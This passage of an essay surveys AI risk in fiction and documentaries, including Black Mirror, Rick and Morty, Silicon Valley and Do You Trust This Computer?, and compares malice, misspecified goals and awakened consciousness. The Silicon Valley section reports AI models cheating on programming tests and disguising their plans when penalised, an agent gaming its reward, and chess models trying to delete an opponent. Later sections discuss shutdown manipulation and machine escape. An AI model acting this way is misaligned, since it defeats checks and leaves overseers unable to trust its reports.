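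The bees are much more useful to Scholes because they can recognize faces as well as find flowers. Officials added face recognition for their own purposes, but it works for anyone who controls the bees. Investigators find an off switch among files that Scholes left behind, and one of them uses it although Detective Karin Parke warns that Scholes probably wants them to. The bees stop for a moment, then kill the 387,036 people who had used the hashtag.

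The robotic bees in "Hated in the Nation" only match faces to a list. They have no opinion about their victims, so none of the victims could have talked them out of an attack. The people who made the list, unlike the bees, had minds, and they sent others to their deaths as a sort of game.

Stuart Russell's drone film *Slaughterbots* appeared about a year later. It closely resembles the episode, but that doesn't show that Russell borrowed from it. People debating real robots have referred more often to another machine from *Black Mirror*.

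### Bella and the dog

The black-and-white "Metalhead" follows Bella (Maxine Peake) across a bleak moor after she and two friends break into a warehouse. A four-legged robot guard kills her friends, plants a tracker in her leg and hunts her for the rest of the episode. The Ringer (2017) pointed out that viewers never learn who built the robot or why.

E-International Relations' *Technological Terror, Killer Robots, and Black Mirror's 'Metalhead'* reads the episode as a story about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Bella "cannot negotiate the way out of her predicament or plead for compassion". The article also notes that nobody can tell whether the robot dog is autonomous or remotely controlled, and suggests that this uncertainty is part of the terror.

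Brooker originally gave the robot dog in "Metalhead" a human operator. SlashFilm's *Why Black Mirror Didn't Dive Into Metalhead's Backstory* quotes him on a scene he cut, in which a man in a distant country leaves the controls while the dog waits under Bella's tree, and "goes and gives his kids a bath". Brooker decided that this was "too on-the-nose". The scene would have weakened the argument that a human in control makes a weapon more merciful, because Bella could not have pleaded with an operator who wasn't listening.

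### Digidog in New York

In December 2020 the New York police acquired Spot, a robot made by Boston Dynamics, and called it Digidog. Critics compared it to the dogs in "Metalhead", whose makers had drawn on the company's videos (Connecticut Public, 2021). One of these critics was city councilman Ben Kallos, according to a New York Daily News report quoted by Joe.My.God. (2021). The backlash grew after someone filmed the robot during an arrest in public housing. The police cancelled the contract, worth about $94,000, on 22 April 2021.

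John Miller, a deputy commissioner, complained to the press that people had "figured out the catchphrases" to "make this evil" (Fortune, 2021). Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, dismissed such reactions as "fiction" (Stuff, 2021).

They had a point about the machine itself. Digidog was unarmed, and TRT World described it as remote-controlled, so it was closer to the version of "Metalhead" that Brooker discarded. But the critics were also concerned about how the police might use it later, and Kallos had proposed a law against arming police robots. Their concern was plausible. The Conversation describes an art project that fitted a Spot with a paintball gun and let strangers fire it over the internet, to the company's annoyance. By 2024 journalists were writing about real robot dogs with guns, and AOL's *How killer robot dogs could become weapons of mass destruction* began with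 Bella's dog, which "does not think or feel; it just kills".

It is difficult to say how much "Metalhead" contributed to Digidog's removal. Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* (2021) blames design, context and timing. The episode gave people a quick way to explain their unease, but they might have objected anyway to an expensive police robot in public housing. In nearly 89,000 English-language tweets about Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots between 2007 and 2020, *Black Mirror* came up only 1,041 times and "Metalhead" 330 times, compared with 400 for *The Terminator*. The police brought Digidog back in April 2023, according to a University of Michigan report (2024).

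### A toaster, a hate campaign and a robot horse

In his accounts of his sources, Brooker doesn't mention research on AI risk. "White Christmas" grew out of a comic idea about someone who puts a consciousness into a toaster, which then falls in love with its owner. Brooker realised that this would be a nightmare for the toaster. Stephen King's story "The Jaunt" partly inspired Joe's endless punishment. "Hated in the Nation" drew on Jon Ronson's book about public shaming and on the threats Brooker received after a 2004 newspaper column. He told Entertainment Weekly that Boston Dynamics' videos had influenced "Metalhead", according to Looper's *Black Mirror Creator Talks The Real-World Inspiration For 'Metalhead'*. He found it creepy that the robots looked so helpless when they fell over.

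Brooker seems to have borrowed little from the researchers who borrowed from him. They sometimes treat his stories as warnings, but *Charlie Brooker interview* (Shepherd, 2019) quotes him as saying that the stories "are not warnings".

The season of April 2025 returned to several of these ideas. In a panel discussion of the season published by Netflix, Brooker said that people tell him every day that something is "a bit 'Black Mirror'". His latest example was a rideable robot horse that looked rather like the dog in "Metalhead", though he said he wasn't accusing anyone of stealing it. The season ends with a sequel to "USS Callister". Brooker had hoped to make the sequel as a limited series, according to The Credits' *"Black Mirror" Creator Charlie Brooker on Remaking Reality* (2025). In it, Daly's copied colleagues have escaped from him into an online game with 30 million players, whom they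 have to rob to stay alive.

"Plaything", from the same season, features digital creatures that can suffer and may also be dangerous. In the 1990s a games journalist, Cameron Walker, looks after a colony of them and becomes convinced that they are alive. When an acquaintance tortures them for fun, Cameron kills him. Decades later he helps the creatures get into a government computer, and they send out a signal that is supposed to join their minds to everyone else's and end human conflict. People collapse all over the country, and the episode ends without showing whether the creatures meant well.

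## Comedy about misunderstood instructions, from Rick and Morty to Silicon Valley

"Plaything" ends without showing what its creatures want. In comedy about machines, the audience usually knows what a person wants, hears the instruction, and watches a machine obey it literally. The joke is the difference between the instruction and the wish, which is also what causes harm when a machine has a misspecified goal. People rarely laugh at a difference they have to work out, so comedy writers keep the instruction short and the wish obvious, which also makes the problem clear. In an episode of *Rick and Morty*, a car gets a three-word instruction, whereas Ultron never gets a definite one in the well over two hours of *Age of Ultron*.

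### "Keep Summer safe"

*Rick and Morty* is an animated series about a brilliant, alcoholic inventor, Rick Sanchez, and his grandson Morty. In "The Ricks Must Be Crazy", from August 2015, Rick's flying car breaks down in another dimension. He and Morty shrink themselves to repair the battery, and Rick tells the car to keep Morty's sister, Summer, safe until they get back.

According to the Rick and Morty Wiki's *The Ricks Must Be Crazy*, a man loses his temper with Summer, and the car slices him up with a laser. It then grabs his friend. Summer begs it not to kill him, so it shoots him in the back with a weaker laser, paralysing him from the waist down. When the police arrive, she forbids it to hurt anyone. It puts its weapons away, scans one of the officers and sends out a living copy of his son, who drowned at seven. The boy asks his father to leave Summer alone, then dissolves into pink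 liquid. Finally, the army surrounds the car. Summer still won't allow any harm, so the car negotiates peace between the planet's humans and its giant telepathic spiders in return for her safety.

| What Summer has ruled out | What the car does | What the instruction still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Cuts a man to pieces | Other people's lives |
| Killing | Paralyses his friend | Injuries |
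| Physical harm | Dissolves a copy of an officer's dead son in front of him | Grief |
| Mental cruelty too | Ends a war | Ice cream without flies |

The treaty causes the last side effect. The planet now caters for spiders, so when Rick takes the children out for ice cream, he finds flies in it and blames Summer.

The Mary Sue's *Rick and Morty Recap* admired the way each new horror "technically" fits Summer's demands. The copied boy may be an exception. Paste (2015) described him as a clone that the car kills as a warning. If that is right, the car has broken her ban on killing anyone, unless it takes "anyone" to exclude people it has made itself, a reading Summer would never have thought to rule out.

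Rick's car understands Summer. It makes fun of the way she talks, and it knows exactly what will devastate a policeman. It could surely predict that she would hate what it was about to do, but Rick had told it to keep her safe and said nothing about her feelings.

Rick might not have minded most of what the car did. He comes back to a traumatised granddaughter and a planet at peace, and complains about dessert. The instruction was nearly right by his standards, but it left out Summer's wishes. A car that learned its values by watching Rick would probably have behaved no better. Aligning this car is harder than usual because its maker and its user want different things.

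### Patching an instruction

Two people can play the same game with any instruction. One writes an order for a very capable machine, and the other looks for the easiest way the machine could obey it that the first person would hate. The first person then bans that method, and the second looks for another, until one of them gives up.

The second player usually has the easier job. Suppose the car has 1,000 harmful ways to keep Summer safe, all of them easier than any harmless one. She would need 1,000 bans if each ruled out a single method, but only about ten if each ruled out half of the methods left. Since she thinks of each ban only after seeing the harm it would have prevented, even broad bans would leave about ten victims. A smarter car that could find a million harmful methods would require about twenty such bans.

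Very broad bans cause problems of their own. If Summer had told the car to do nothing that upset anybody, it could not have made peace, since there must have been soldiers or spiders who wanted to keep fighting. It might have had to do nothing while the army opened fire.

Summer could have done better by having the car describe each plan and wait for her approval. The question "Shall I cut this man up?" includes the part she would object to, unlike Clu's question to Kevin Flynn in *Tron: Legacy*. But asking takes time, and the general outside is counting down. Summer would also have approved the treaty without foreseeing the flies. The simplest remedy is capability control. A car with good locks and no lasers would have far fewer ways to obey Rick, and the first man, who had no weapon, might have gone away.

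### Passing the butter

An earlier *Rick and Morty* joke, from 2014, is about the opposite problem. Rick builds a little robot at the breakfast table. It asks what its purpose is, he tells it to pass the butter, and it does. When it asks again and gets the same answer, it says, "Oh my God," and Rick welcomes it to the club.

The butter robot in *Rick and Morty* carries out its instruction perfectly, but Rick has given it more of a mind than passing butter needs. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a very clever machine could pass butter forever without minding, so the robot's dismay must come from a separate wish for a purpose that matters, which Rick either built in or failed to keep out. Greta's digital copy in *Black Mirror* is in much the same position when she has to make toast, but the episode doesn't treat this as comedy.

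### Gilfoyle orders lunch

HBO's *Silicon Valley* (2014 to 2019) follows Pied Piper, a start-up that the programmer Richard Hendricks (Thomas Middleditch) founds on a new way of compressing data. In a 2018 episode, his colleague Gilfoyle (Martin Starr) decides to help with an AI project because he fears Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on the website LessWrong in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Critics reply that once the superintelligence existed, it would gain nothing by punishing them.

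By the last season, Gilfoyle has his own AI, called Son of Anton. In that season's first episode, described in The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley's final season puts Pied Piper at the top*, his colleague Dinesh (Kumail Nanjiani) asks for one too so that he can avoid dealing with people. The two programs send each other seven million emails and crash the company's network. Presumably each was supposed to answer its messages, and nobody had specified when either should stop.

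Two better examples come in "RussFest", the second-to-last episode of *Silicon Valley*. Gilfoyle, short of time, asks the AI to find cheap burgers for the office and to remove the bugs from some software. It has 4,000 pounds of raw beef patties delivered and deletes the software (Morrow, *AI can get you hamburgers, thousands of them if you’re not careful*).

The show doesn't explain the beef order, but the word "cheap" could account for it. At a quarter of a pound each, 4,000 pounds makes 16,000 patties. Suppose a restaurant charges $6 for a burger, a wholesaler charges $1 for a patty but sells only in bulk, and the office has 50 people. Lunch from the restaurant would cost $300 and the wholesaler's delivery would cost $16,000, even though each patty costs one-sixth as much as a restaurant burger. Gilfoyle wanted cooked burgers at a low total price.

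Gilfoyle suggests that the AI may have found that the most efficient way to remove the bugs was "to get rid of all the software", which he calls "technically and statistically correct". If a program has 200 bugs and a good engineer fixes 180 but adds 10, 30 remain, whereas deleting the program leaves none. Gilfoyle adds that he will never know for sure, because neural networks are something of a black box. The uncertainty matters because he would correct a machine that misread the order differently from one that read it correctly and found a loophole.

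Patching this instruction is as hard as patching Rick's. Gilfoyle could also require the software to pass its tests, but then the AI might tamper with the tests, as real systems have done. *AI alignment*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes models that openly planned to cheat on programming tests and then did. When the company penalised them for it, many learned to disguise their plans and kept cheating, so the patch made the problem harder to see. The same page describes a program that drove a boat in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because its designers had rewarded it for hitting targets instead of finishing the race. In a 2025 chess study, some models that faced a stronger opponent tried to delete it.

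Chatbots are less literal in ordinary conversation. *alignment is proven tractable*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that language models mostly follow the spirit of a request. If a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, a model can infer that the dog has probably died and suggest asking a parent. Such a model would be unlikely to order two tons of beef. The boat and the chess games show that literal obedience still occurs when a machine is working towards a score or a win.

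Richard bans the AI from company work, but when Pied Piper's new network, PiperNet, starts to fail in front of a festival crowd, he gives the AI complete access to it. Dinesh compares this to having a robot change a tyre while the car is on the freeway. The network suddenly starts working, and nobody knows why.

### Four dots and three dots

In the finale, "Exit Event", Pied Piper is days away from putting PiperNet on hundreds of millions of phones. Richard notices that a text message he sent with four dots arrived with three. According to The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley goes big and goes home* (2019), this frightens him because the network has compressed a message that it should not have been able to read.

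The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A program compresses data by finding patterns, and good encryption leaves no patterns to find. Data without patterns can rarely be compressed, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. Fewer than one in 500 strings of random bits can be shortened by ten bits or more. A network built to compress everything can therefore do better by breaking encryption first. Richard had wanted to build a private internet, and nobody asked the network to break encryption, but doing so is an instrumental goal, a step toward saving space as he had told it to.

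Gilfoyle concludes that PiperNet will keep learning until it can get past all encryption. "All" is too strong, since nobody can break a message encrypted with a secret, random key that is as long as the message and never reused. But such keys are so awkward to share that hardly anyone uses them. Banks, hospitals and armies rely on methods that a capable enough machine might break.

If the team cancels the launch, somebody else might pick up the idea. They decide to fail so badly in public that, according to Entertainment Weekly's *Silicon Valley boss on cliffhanger series finale, who popped up—and who didn't* (2019), nobody will attempt to re-create their work. Dinesh knows how much he wants the money, so he asks his friends to revoke his access and ignore anything he says. This is capability control that a person requests for himself, and it nearly ruins the plan, because when employees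 find and repair Gilfoyle's sabotaged code, only Dinesh is in a position to put the bad version back. Gilfoyle restores Dinesh's access just in time. Phones across the country then give off a tone that brings out thousands of rats, and Pied Piper closes in disgrace.

The strongest argument for sabotaging PiperNet is timing. The network has no central control, so nobody can recall it once it is on people's phones, while sabotaging it needlessly would cost only money. The argument for secrecy is weaker, because destroying the network does nothing to repair the encryption, which anyone with a similar machine could still break. A rival firm, YaoNet, had already copied Pied Piper's technology and was hoping to learn how to make it work at scale. The failure also loses its value as a deterrent. When the friends visit their old house ten years later and offer themselves as a warning to a young woman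 who lives there, she has never heard of Pied Piper.

Those ten years could still have been useful if anyone had spent them replacing the weak encryption. By then Gilfoyle and Dinesh run a cybersecurity firm, Richard teaches ethics at Stanford, and Monica, another of the conspirators, apparently works for the National Security Agency. They are well placed to warn people, but they keep the secret. A warning might have sent others looking for the same method, which is a real risk, but the group could have told only a few people who maintain the encryption.

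Anthropic and OpenAI took roughly this middle course in a joint statement in December 2026, after their researchers found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods. Unlike Richard, they publicly urged a faster move to stronger encryption, and they treated the likelihood that others would make similar discoveries as a reason to keep looking.

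Richard has also kept a copy. When he offers to show it to a documentary crew, he can't find the flash drive. Alec Berg, who wrote and directed the episode, told Entertainment Weekly that he liked the idea of people who create a "doomsday device" and then forget where they put it. Gallaga concluded in *Uncanny Valley* that nobody should trust Richard with a technology that big.

### What the consultants suggested

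For years Berg and the co-creator Mike Judge had planned a similar ending, in which Richard sacrifices his company, though not by sabotaging it. Berg told Hunt (2019), in *Powering Down*, that Richard had in effect "invented fire", and that they meant him to give it to everyone rather than sell it because that would do more good. They settled on the final version while writing the last season. In TV Insider's *‘Silicon Valley’ Series Finale*, Judge said their technical consultants had told them about the "theoretical possibility of the end of encryption". This is unusually clear evidence that advisers changed a plot, though Judge didn't say which consultant raised the possibility or where the idea came from.

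The show took technical advice throughout. Vinith Misra, a researcher at IBM, created the fictional compression algorithm, according to Fortune (2015). Jonathan Dotan led the consultants, who read scripts and watched rough cuts. When Judge trimmed a scene in "RussFest", Dotan asked him to restore a line in which Richard swears at gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. The idea for the rats came from another consultant, Todd Silverstein, whose downstairs neighbour had once driven vermin into Silverstein's flat with a sonic repellent. A writer, Sarah Walker, then remembered that the company in the show was called Pied Piper.

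The writers had not always taken AI so seriously. Fortune (2016) reported that in a June 2016 episode, Richard dismisses the idea that something like Skynet could take over the world. Ten years later, Judge told The Ankler in *‘Silicon Valley’ Creators* (2026) that people might find the finale "more relevant now".

Kari Wahlgren, who voices the car in *Rick and Morty*, improvised some rude lines as a joke while recording another episode, and the writers thought it would be funny if the car talked back. This account of the car's origin does not involve AI research.

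### Meeseeks alignment

Neither comedy seems to have become a standard teaching example among alignment researchers, who can use real cases such as the boat. The closest is a proposal based on another *Rick and Morty* episode, about Meeseeks, blue creatures that appear at the press of a button. Their only wish is to vanish, which they do after carrying out one request. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) suggests building an AI whose final goal is its own shutdown and promising to shut it down once it finishes a task. The AI would then work hard to be switched off, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which resists shutdown.

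The proposal's one real attraction is that the machine's makers could test whether it has the intended goal by offering it its off switch. A machine with a hidden plan would have to shut itself down to pass, and so give up the plan unless it expected someone to turn it back on.

The episode, "Meeseeks and Destroy" (2014), illustrates the main objection. Morty's father, Jerry, asks a Meeseeks to take two strokes off his golf game. It can't, so it summons others to help, and they can't either. Desperate to vanish, they decide to kill Jerry, because he would then take no strokes. An AI that wanted to be switched off could likewise skip its task and frighten its operators into shutting it down.

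## Documentary films about AI risk

Documentary makers can film Stuart Russell, caption him as a Berkeley professor and let him describe a danger outright, whereas comedy writers have to invent a car or a network to show how an instruction goes wrong. Viewers of a documentary know whose claim it is and can check years later whether it was right. But documentary makers also rely on much of what makes drama work, including music, clips from feature films and heavy cutting, which may reduce an hour's interview to twenty seconds on screen.

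### From Kurzweil to a robot footballer

Barry Ptolemy's *Transcendent Man* (2009) and Doug Wolens's *The Singularity* (2012) both treat the danger of AI as one topic among many. Ptolemy's film, which has solemn music by Philip Glass, follows the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines and stop ageing. Ptolemy also interviewed more worried people, including the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who predicts a war between those who want to build godlike machines and those who want to stop them. Wolens's film is more like a seminar, with interviews arranged by topic. The speakers include Eliezer Yudkowsky, David Chalmers, Christof Koch and the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

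Werner Herzog's *Lo and Behold* (2016) is about the internet, and one of its ten chapters covers AI. Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's early work on self-driving cars, explains that when one such car makes a mistake, all the others can learn from it. The roboticist Joydeep Biswas admits to loving his best football-playing robot. Elon Musk, who talks mainly about Mars, describes the risk most clearly. He imagines an investment fund that tells its AI only to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI buys shares in arms makers, bets against consumer goods and starts a war. This example of a misspecified goal is as clear as any in the feature films, but it takes up only a few sentences, while Herzog gives a whole chapter to solar flares that might knock out the network.

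### *Do You Trust This Computer?*

Chris Paine, best known for *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, focused on the dangers of AI in his 78-minute documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* The film opened in Los Angeles on 5 April 2018, three weeks after Stephen Hawking's death, and Paine dedicated it to him.

Paine interviewed more than two dozen people for the film. The academics are Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, Jerry Kaplan and Michal Kosinski of Stanford, Hod Lipson of Columbia, Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer, and Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka, who builds lifelike androids. Musk, Kurzweil, Thrun, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Shivon Zilis of OpenAI, and the company heads Rana el Kaliouby, Sean Gourley, Scott Phoenix and Justin Wisz come from industry. The film's other industry figures are Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI team Google Brain, and David Ferrucci, who led the work on IBM's quiz-playing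 computer Watson. Paine also interviewed the journalists John Markoff and Hannes Grassegger, the writers James Barrat and Tim Urban, the military experts Peter Singer and Christine Fox, and two doctors, Brian Herman and Enrique Jacome.

Jonathan Nolan, the co-creator of *Westworld*, speaks more often than any of them. He has nearly thirty remarks in The Film Collaborative's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Dialogue List* (2018), compared with about twenty for Russell and thirteen for Musk. The main claims come in this order:

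| Subject | Claim | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Companies may know more about you than your mother does | Kaplan |
| Jobs | America's four million professional drivers will be "unemployed soon" | Barrat |
| Companions | AIs will be very good at manipulating people's feelings | Nolan |
| Weapons | Autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction, because one person can launch any number | Russell |
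| Superintelligence | An AI could destroy humanity without hating it, as road builders destroy an anthill | Musk |
| Consciousness | Nobody knows what it would mean for a robot to be conscious | Kaplan |
| Elections | Even a crude AI can do enormous damage | Nolan |
| The way out | People must merge with AI or be left behind | Musk |
| The worst case | An AI could become an immortal dictator | Musk |

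Paine alternates between existing technology and machines that nobody had built. Kosinski best connects the two by describing what amounts to a misspecified goal in Facebook's newsfeed, a product that nearly two billion people were using. He says the newsfeed program had the task of keeping users engaged, and it succeeded without understanding that some of the news was false.

Musk's remark about the dictator comes last and got the most attention. He says that a company or small group with a "god-like" superintelligence could take over the world. Human dictators at least die, but an AI never would, so it could become "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape". His argument shifts here from people ruling through an obedient AI to an AI ruling by itself. His remedy, to "democratize" AI so that no small group controls it, might help against the first danger but could make the second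 worse, because more people would then be able to build a machine that nobody controls. Musk is right that a dictator's death matters, since Spain became a democracy within a few years of Franco's. But a dictatorship can last without an immortal leader, as North Korea's has by outliving two of its rulers.

### "Beat for dramatic purposes"

The dialogue list includes notes about sound and pictures, and many of them could come from a thriller, such as "Beat for dramatic purposes" and "visual moment to give Elon a breath". The first film clip shows the robot foot crushing a skull in *Terminator 2*. Nolan then complains that Hollywood has "cried wolf" so often that the public has stopped listening. The clip illustrates his complaint well, but Paine keeps using feature films to introduce real technology. For example, a killer robot from *RoboCop* leads into footage of actual military machines.

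In one passage, the editing introduces an error. A caption gives the date 28 July 2015, and newsreaders report an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Tegmark then says that "this open letter" asks researchers to aim for beneficial intelligence instead of "pure undirected intelligence". His description fits the Future of Life Institute's letter of January 2015 much better than the one in the news reports, but viewers would naturally assume that there was only one letter.

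Other claims go by too fast for viewers to check. Kosinski says that if you printed one day's data from everyone on Earth, at 500 megabytes each, the stack of paper would reach the sun four times over. His figure is for 2012, when 7 billion people would have produced 3.5 billion billion characters in a day. At 6,000 characters a sheet, that is about 580 trillion sheets, or a stack of 58 million kilometres, less than halfway to the sun. The stack would reach the sun three times if you printed each character as eight ones and zeros. Kosinski may have meant this, but he doesn't say so.

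### Musk's free weekend

Elon Musk paid for anyone in the world to stream Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* free on its opening weekend. He said it was important "that a lot people see this movie", in an announcement quoted in Digital Trends' *Documentary ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ free to stream* (2018). He also sent the link to his 21 million Twitter followers, according to Brown's *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie*.

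The only viewing figure comes from Musk, who tweeted that the film had 5 million views in 36 hours, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018). He didn't say how long someone had to watch for it to count as a view. Even if everyone watched to the end, the film had fewer than half as many viewers as "Death Benefit", a *Person of Interest* episode from April 2014.

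Reviewers found the film alarming but thin. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018) described it as engaging, "if not exactly in-depth", and The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, “Do You Trust This Computer?”* called it "awfully simple". Journalists, not AI researchers, wrote most of the published criticism. GeekWire's *Elon Musk in “Do You Trust This Computer?”* referred readers to Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, for a different view. It also suggested that Horvitz, Ferrucci and Thrun might be less afraid of a machine takeover than the others.

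The harshest review, Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing About AI*, objected that Paine never asked his speakers what their own companies were doing to prevent the future they described. El Kaliouby teaches first-graders how her software reads their smiles, but Paine doesn't mention that her company, Affectiva, was developing it to make advertising more effective. Gourley talks about lost jobs and military AI, but not about his firm's early customers, which included Walmart and the CIA's investment arm. Paine told an interviewer that film-makers don't have all the answers and that he trusted audiences to do some of the work. That is a reasonable reply to critics who wanted solutions, but audiences can't take a speaker's business interests into account if nobody mentions them.

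The same objection applies to Musk. He warns about DeepMind and recommends merging with AI, but nobody in the dialogue mentions that he had co-founded DeepMind's rival OpenAI, or that his company Neuralink makes brain implants. Zilis, who supports the idea of merging by explaining how slowly people get information out of their heads, also worked for Neuralink. These ties would have been useful to know about, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

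### Google's cooling system and Ferrucci's forecast

Musk's most specific claim is that DeepMind's AI had "administrator-level access to Google's servers" to save energy. He says this required "complete control of the data centers", and that a small software update could therefore let the AI take over all of Google and read everybody's data.

DeepMind did have a program that helped run Google's data centres. In 2016 it announced that the program had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. The program recommended settings for equipment such as pumps and chillers, and Google's staff decided whether to use them. In August 2018, four months after the film's premiere, DeepMind announced that the program was now adjusting the cooling itself. The data centre's control system checked each instruction against safety limits, and staff could take back control at any time. Musk was therefore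 right that people would hand over more control to save money, but he greatly overstated how much, because a program that controls cooling equipment can't read anyone's email. A superintelligence might find a way from the cooling system into email, but the cooling program was nothing like a superintelligence, and nobody from DeepMind appears in the film to explain this.

Ferrucci's forecast has held up better. He says that in "three to five years" a computer will be able to learn on its own how to understand, "not unlike the way the human mind works". Counting from the film's release, that is between April 2021 and April 2023. The prediction was bold in 2018, when, as Ferrucci says in the film, most language programs didn't build logical models of the world and only looked at how words appear alongside other words.

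OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, well within his range. It could explain a joke, answer new questions and write simple programs. If that counts as understanding, Ferrucci got the date right, but he probably didn't expect the method. ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, using a much larger version of the approach he had found lacking. Researchers have since found that such prediction can produce a model of the world. In 2022, a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello was found to have built an internal record of where the pieces were. The weakest part of the forecast is the comparison with the human mind, since ChatGPT learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

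A reviewer for Nonfics predicted in 2018 that the film would be largely obsolete within months. Barrat's claim about drivers has held up worst. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but the United States had more than two million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, slightly more than in 2018.

### The same match, told twice

Greg Kohs's *AlphaGo* (2017) covers the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Lee won one of the five games, which is a high point of the film. Paine's speakers also discuss the match. Lee's win contradicts Urban's conclusion that once an AI "wrap[s] its tentacles" around a skill, "it is unstoppable".

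Greg Kohs had close access to DeepMind for his documentary *AlphaGo*, and his experts are the people who built the program and the people who played against it. The European champion, Fan Hui, loses to AlphaGo, joins the team as an adviser and comes to admire its play. The film ends with the hopeful idea that machines can help people find new beauty in an old game. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence of one match. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result is little evidence of what an AI would do with a goal that is hard to define.

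Tonje Hessen Schei's *iHuman* (2019), like Paine's film, includes interviews with Russell, Tegmark and Kosinski. But Schei's main subject is how governments and companies use AI to control people, and she also interviewed Ben Wizner, a civil liberties lawyer, and Philip Alston, a United Nations expert on human rights. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told her that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". This resembles Musk's remark, but the rulers could be human, which suits Schei's argument better.

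### Two Sam Altmans

By 2026 documentary makers most wanted to interview the heads of AI companies. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's *The AI Doc* includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind (Liedtke, 2026, *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk*). Altman didn't answer Adam Bhala Lough's interview requests, so Lough built a chatbot version of him for *Deepfaking Sam Altman*. Valerie Veatch told *Documentary* magazine that she interviewed people by webcam for *Ghost in the Machine*, which is hostile to the industry, because she couldn't get funding.

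The tone is also more personal. Roher was about to become a father when he began *The AI Doc* (2026), and in October he told Democracy Now!, "I'm really scared." His film features both Yudkowsky, who advises against having children, and the optimist Peter Diamandis, who had appeared in *Transcendent Man* seventeen years earlier. Roher and Veatch both interviewed the linguist Emily Bender. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, praised Veatch's research but called *The AI Doc* "a vehicle for hype".

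Musk, who had paid to make Paine's film available worldwide, did not give Roher an interview. In September 2026, Alex Gibney showed a documentary about Musk in Venice, in which an AI avatar answers questions using Musk's own statements (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

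## Malice, misspecified goals and awakened consciousness compared

In *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Elon Musk compares a dangerous AI to road builders who destroy an anthill without any ill will towards ants. Machines in feature films, by contrast, are often hostile to people. Screenwriters mostly explain the harm machines do in one of three ways. In stories of malice, the AI hates people or wants to hurt them. In stories of misspecified goals, the AI does harm by fulfilling a goal that leaves out something its author cared about. In stories of awakened consciousness, the AI becomes aware and then resists its makers.

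Each explanation calls for a different remedy. An angry machine would need to be calmed, and rewording its goal wouldn't help. A machine that is carrying out a bad order without anger would need a better order. If the machine is a prisoner with a grievance, the obvious remedy is to free it.

### Two tests

To tell the explanations apart, it helps to ask whether the machine would still cause harm if it felt nothing, and whether a well-worded goal would prevent that harm.

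Suppose a hospital robot smothers its patients. If it acted out of resentment, a robot without feelings would have left them alone, and the hospital's manager could not have saved them by rewriting its goal. If it was following the manager's order to reduce the number of patients in pain, it could have killed them without feeling anything, and a better order would have saved them.

Feelings matter in both malice and awakened consciousness, so these questions don't separate the two. Asking whether the machine would have attacked people who had always treated it well helps to tell them apart.

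"Worded well" has to mean that the words capture what the person who set the goal wanted. Otherwise every harmful goal would count as badly worded, including a murderer's clear order to kill. A machine without feelings could also seek people's pain because somebody gave it that goal, and it would then look malicious even though the malice was its maker's.

The table applies both tests to twelve works. For series, the year is that of the relevant episodes.

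| Work and machine | Year | Harm remains without feelings? | Harm vanishes with a better goal? | Explanation | Doubtful point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tron: Legacy*, Clu | 2010 | Yes | Yes | Misspecified goal | He enjoys games that don't serve his goal |
| *Person of Interest*, Samaritan | 2014 | Yes | Perhaps | Misspecified goal or human misuse | Greer wanted an AI to take command |
| *Transcendence*, Will | 2014 | Probably | Yes | Misspecified goal | People fear more harm than he does |
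| *Big Hero 6*, Baymax | 2014 | Yes | No | Human misuse | Hiro comes to regret his order |
| *Ex Machina*, Ava | 2015 | Probably | Unclear | Awakened consciousness or an instrumental goal | Nobody knows what she feels |
| *Age of Ultron*, Ultron | 2015 | Unclear | Probably not | Malice | He says he wants peace |
| *Rick and Morty*, the car | 2015 | Yes | Yes | Misspecified goal | Rick might not mind the results |
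| *Westworld*, the hosts | 2016 | Partly | No | Awakened consciousness | Ford arranged the revolt |
| "Hated in the Nation", the bees | 2016 | Yes | No | Human misuse | The public helps to pick the victims |
| *Upgrade*, STEM | 2018 | Yes | Unclear | None fits well | Nobody seems to have given STEM its aim |
| *I Am Mother*, Mother | 2019 | Yes | Perhaps | Misspecified goal | The fault may lie in her forecast |
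| *Silicon Valley*, PiperNet | 2019 | Yes | Yes | Misspecified goal | The team stops it before the launch |

### Four hard cases

Ultron is a case of a misspecified goal only if he took his aims from Stark's talk of peace. They more likely came with the alien gem, in which case wording Stark's goal better would not have helped. Malice is the best label because of Ultron's temper, though he might have tried to destroy humanity even if he had been calm.

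Ava could easily be both a captive and a goal-seeker. The threat to her memory is enough to explain why she tried to escape, even if she felt nothing. Her consciousness, if she had any, affects whether she had a right to escape. If Nathan built her to escape, she did what he asked, but viewers never learn what goal, if any, he gave her, so the test about wording is little use here.

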